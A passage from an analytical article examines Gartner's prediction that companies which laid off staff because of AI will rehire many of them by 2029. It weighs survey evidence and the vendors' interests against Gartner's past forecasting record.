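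The framework may come too late for some companies. Tilo reports that Careerminds, a company that helps laid-off workers find jobs, studied organisations that had made AI-led layoffs. Of these, 32.7% had already rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% for more than half. If every organisation had cut the same number of roles, at least 26% of the roles overall would have been refilled (0.327 × 25% + 0.356 × 50%), even if the remaining organisations had refilled none.

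This fits Gartner's forecast better than Visier's rate of 5.3% does, because it covers only organisations that cut jobs due to AI. It suggests that 30% might be too low if "rehired" means refilling roles. But Tilo gives no sample size, and organisations that regretted their layoffs may have been more willing to answer.

### One forecast, several remedies

Tilo also cites a survey of more than 2,000 adults in the United States and Britain by SHL, which sells tests of workers' skills. It found that 51% of those replaced by AI would want a substantial pay rise before returning. This gives some support to Gartner's claim that rehiring will cost more, though workers may not get the rise they ask for. SHL blames the problem on employers that lack an objective measure of what their workers can do, so it too recommends something close to what it sells.

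Rehiring has become an argument for Gartner's advice to CIOs, its advice to HR chiefs and SHL's tests. All three could be justified, since a company may misjudge its AI, its workload and its staff at the same time. But because the forecast supports all three, it gives an executive no reason to choose one over another.

The exact figure also matters less than its prominence suggests, because planning the work before cutting staff would be just as sensible if Gartner had forecast 10%, and so would most of the advice in the four shifts. The 30% mainly makes the problem seem urgent. Gartner has an interest in that because it sells advice, and it announced the planning framework alongside its HR conferences in Florida and Sydney. This doesn't show that the analysts made up the figure to sell anything, but it does make their forecasting record important.

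### How Gartner makes its predictions

In research for clients, Gartner has called its predictions "Strategic Planning Assumptions" and said it developed them from a few critical trends to help organisations plan. This aim is looser than estimating a probability, because an assumption can help with planning even if it turns out to be wrong.

Colleagues review an analyst's work before Gartner publishes it. In *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010), a senior analyst said that publishing took 42 days and required two peer reviews, then approval from the subject area's leader and a team manager. As many as 16 or 17 people might review something important and controversial. Gartner also pointed to its "rigorous" peer review when Tech Monitor asked how analysts work out their predictions. Such reviews can catch weak arguments, but only a later check can show whether a forecast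 came true.

Pollock and Williams, who study technology markets, saw one such check by chance. At a conference, a Gartner analyst showed more than 200 practitioners his old predictions and asked them to vote on how they had turned out. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be mainstream on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few hands went up, so he asked how many campuses had courses taught partly online, and a few more hands went up. He had also predicted that Western Governors University, an early online university, would have a dramatic impact. He now argued that it had succeeded by making other universities think about technology.

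The two researchers concluded that Gartner defends some of its work much more carefully than the rest. It has a detailed process behind its rankings of technology vendors, and vendors that rank poorly may complain. Its speculative predictions face much less scrutiny, and wrong ones seemed to do little harm to its reputation. The rehiring prediction looks more like these speculative predictions, since no vendor loses a sale because of it.

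### How past predictions have fared

The nearest thing to a systematic check of Gartner's predictions is one it did itself. In 1997, Gartner evaluated 400 planning assumptions from 1992 and judged 71% accurate, according to Computerworld Australia's *Then and now... do IT analysts ever get it right?*. The rate ranged from 68% for business applications and their development to 73% for platforms and operating systems. In 2019, Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer claimed an accuracy rate of 80% over the years, according to Computerworld New Zealand.

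Such rates mean little without a list of the predictions, because easy ones can hide poor results on hard ones. Gartner counted about 284 of the 400 assumptions as accurate. If 250 had been obvious enough for anyone to get right, only about 34 of the other 150, or 23%, would have come true.

Rival firms have the same problem. Campbell (2015), in *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, complained that he had never seen a track record from Gartner, IDC or Forrester. He claimed his own firm, Nucleus Research, had been right on 94.2% of 120 predictions. That could mean Nucleus forecasts well, chooses safe predictions or grades itself generously.

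Some of Gartner's predictions have been badly wrong. It expected Symbian, a phone operating system, to lead the market in 2012, but Symbian had collapsed by then. Plummer's 2019 list included a forecast that the World Health Organization would identify online shopping as an addictive disorder by 2024, which it did not do. Critics chose most of these examples because they were wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often Gartner's predictions fail.

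Gartner's earlier forecasts about jobs are closer to the rehiring prediction. In 2014, its research chief said that software, robots and smart machines would take over one in three jobs by 2025 (Barajas, 2014). Nothing on that scale had happened by 2025. Gartner (2017) predicted that by 2020 AI would create more jobs than it eliminated. It now expects this to happen from 2028.

Horses for Sources, the blog of Gartner's competitor HfS, called the 2017 forecast a complete reversal and complained that Gartner gave no real example of how the new jobs would arise. The complaint seems fair, but the charge of a reversal is less so, because machines could take over a third of jobs while companies created even more. Still, Gartner moved the date of net job creation by eight years, which suggests that its analysts find timing difficult.

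Computerworld Australia reached a similar view after comparing old predictions with events. It thought analysts were good at identifying major trends, but less reliable when they gave more detail or looked further ahead. For instance, Gartner expected most leading software design tools to support object-oriented methods by 1994, but they didn't until 1998. If the pattern still holds, Gartner is more likely to be right that companies will regret some AI layoffs than that they will need to rehire 30% of the people by 2029.
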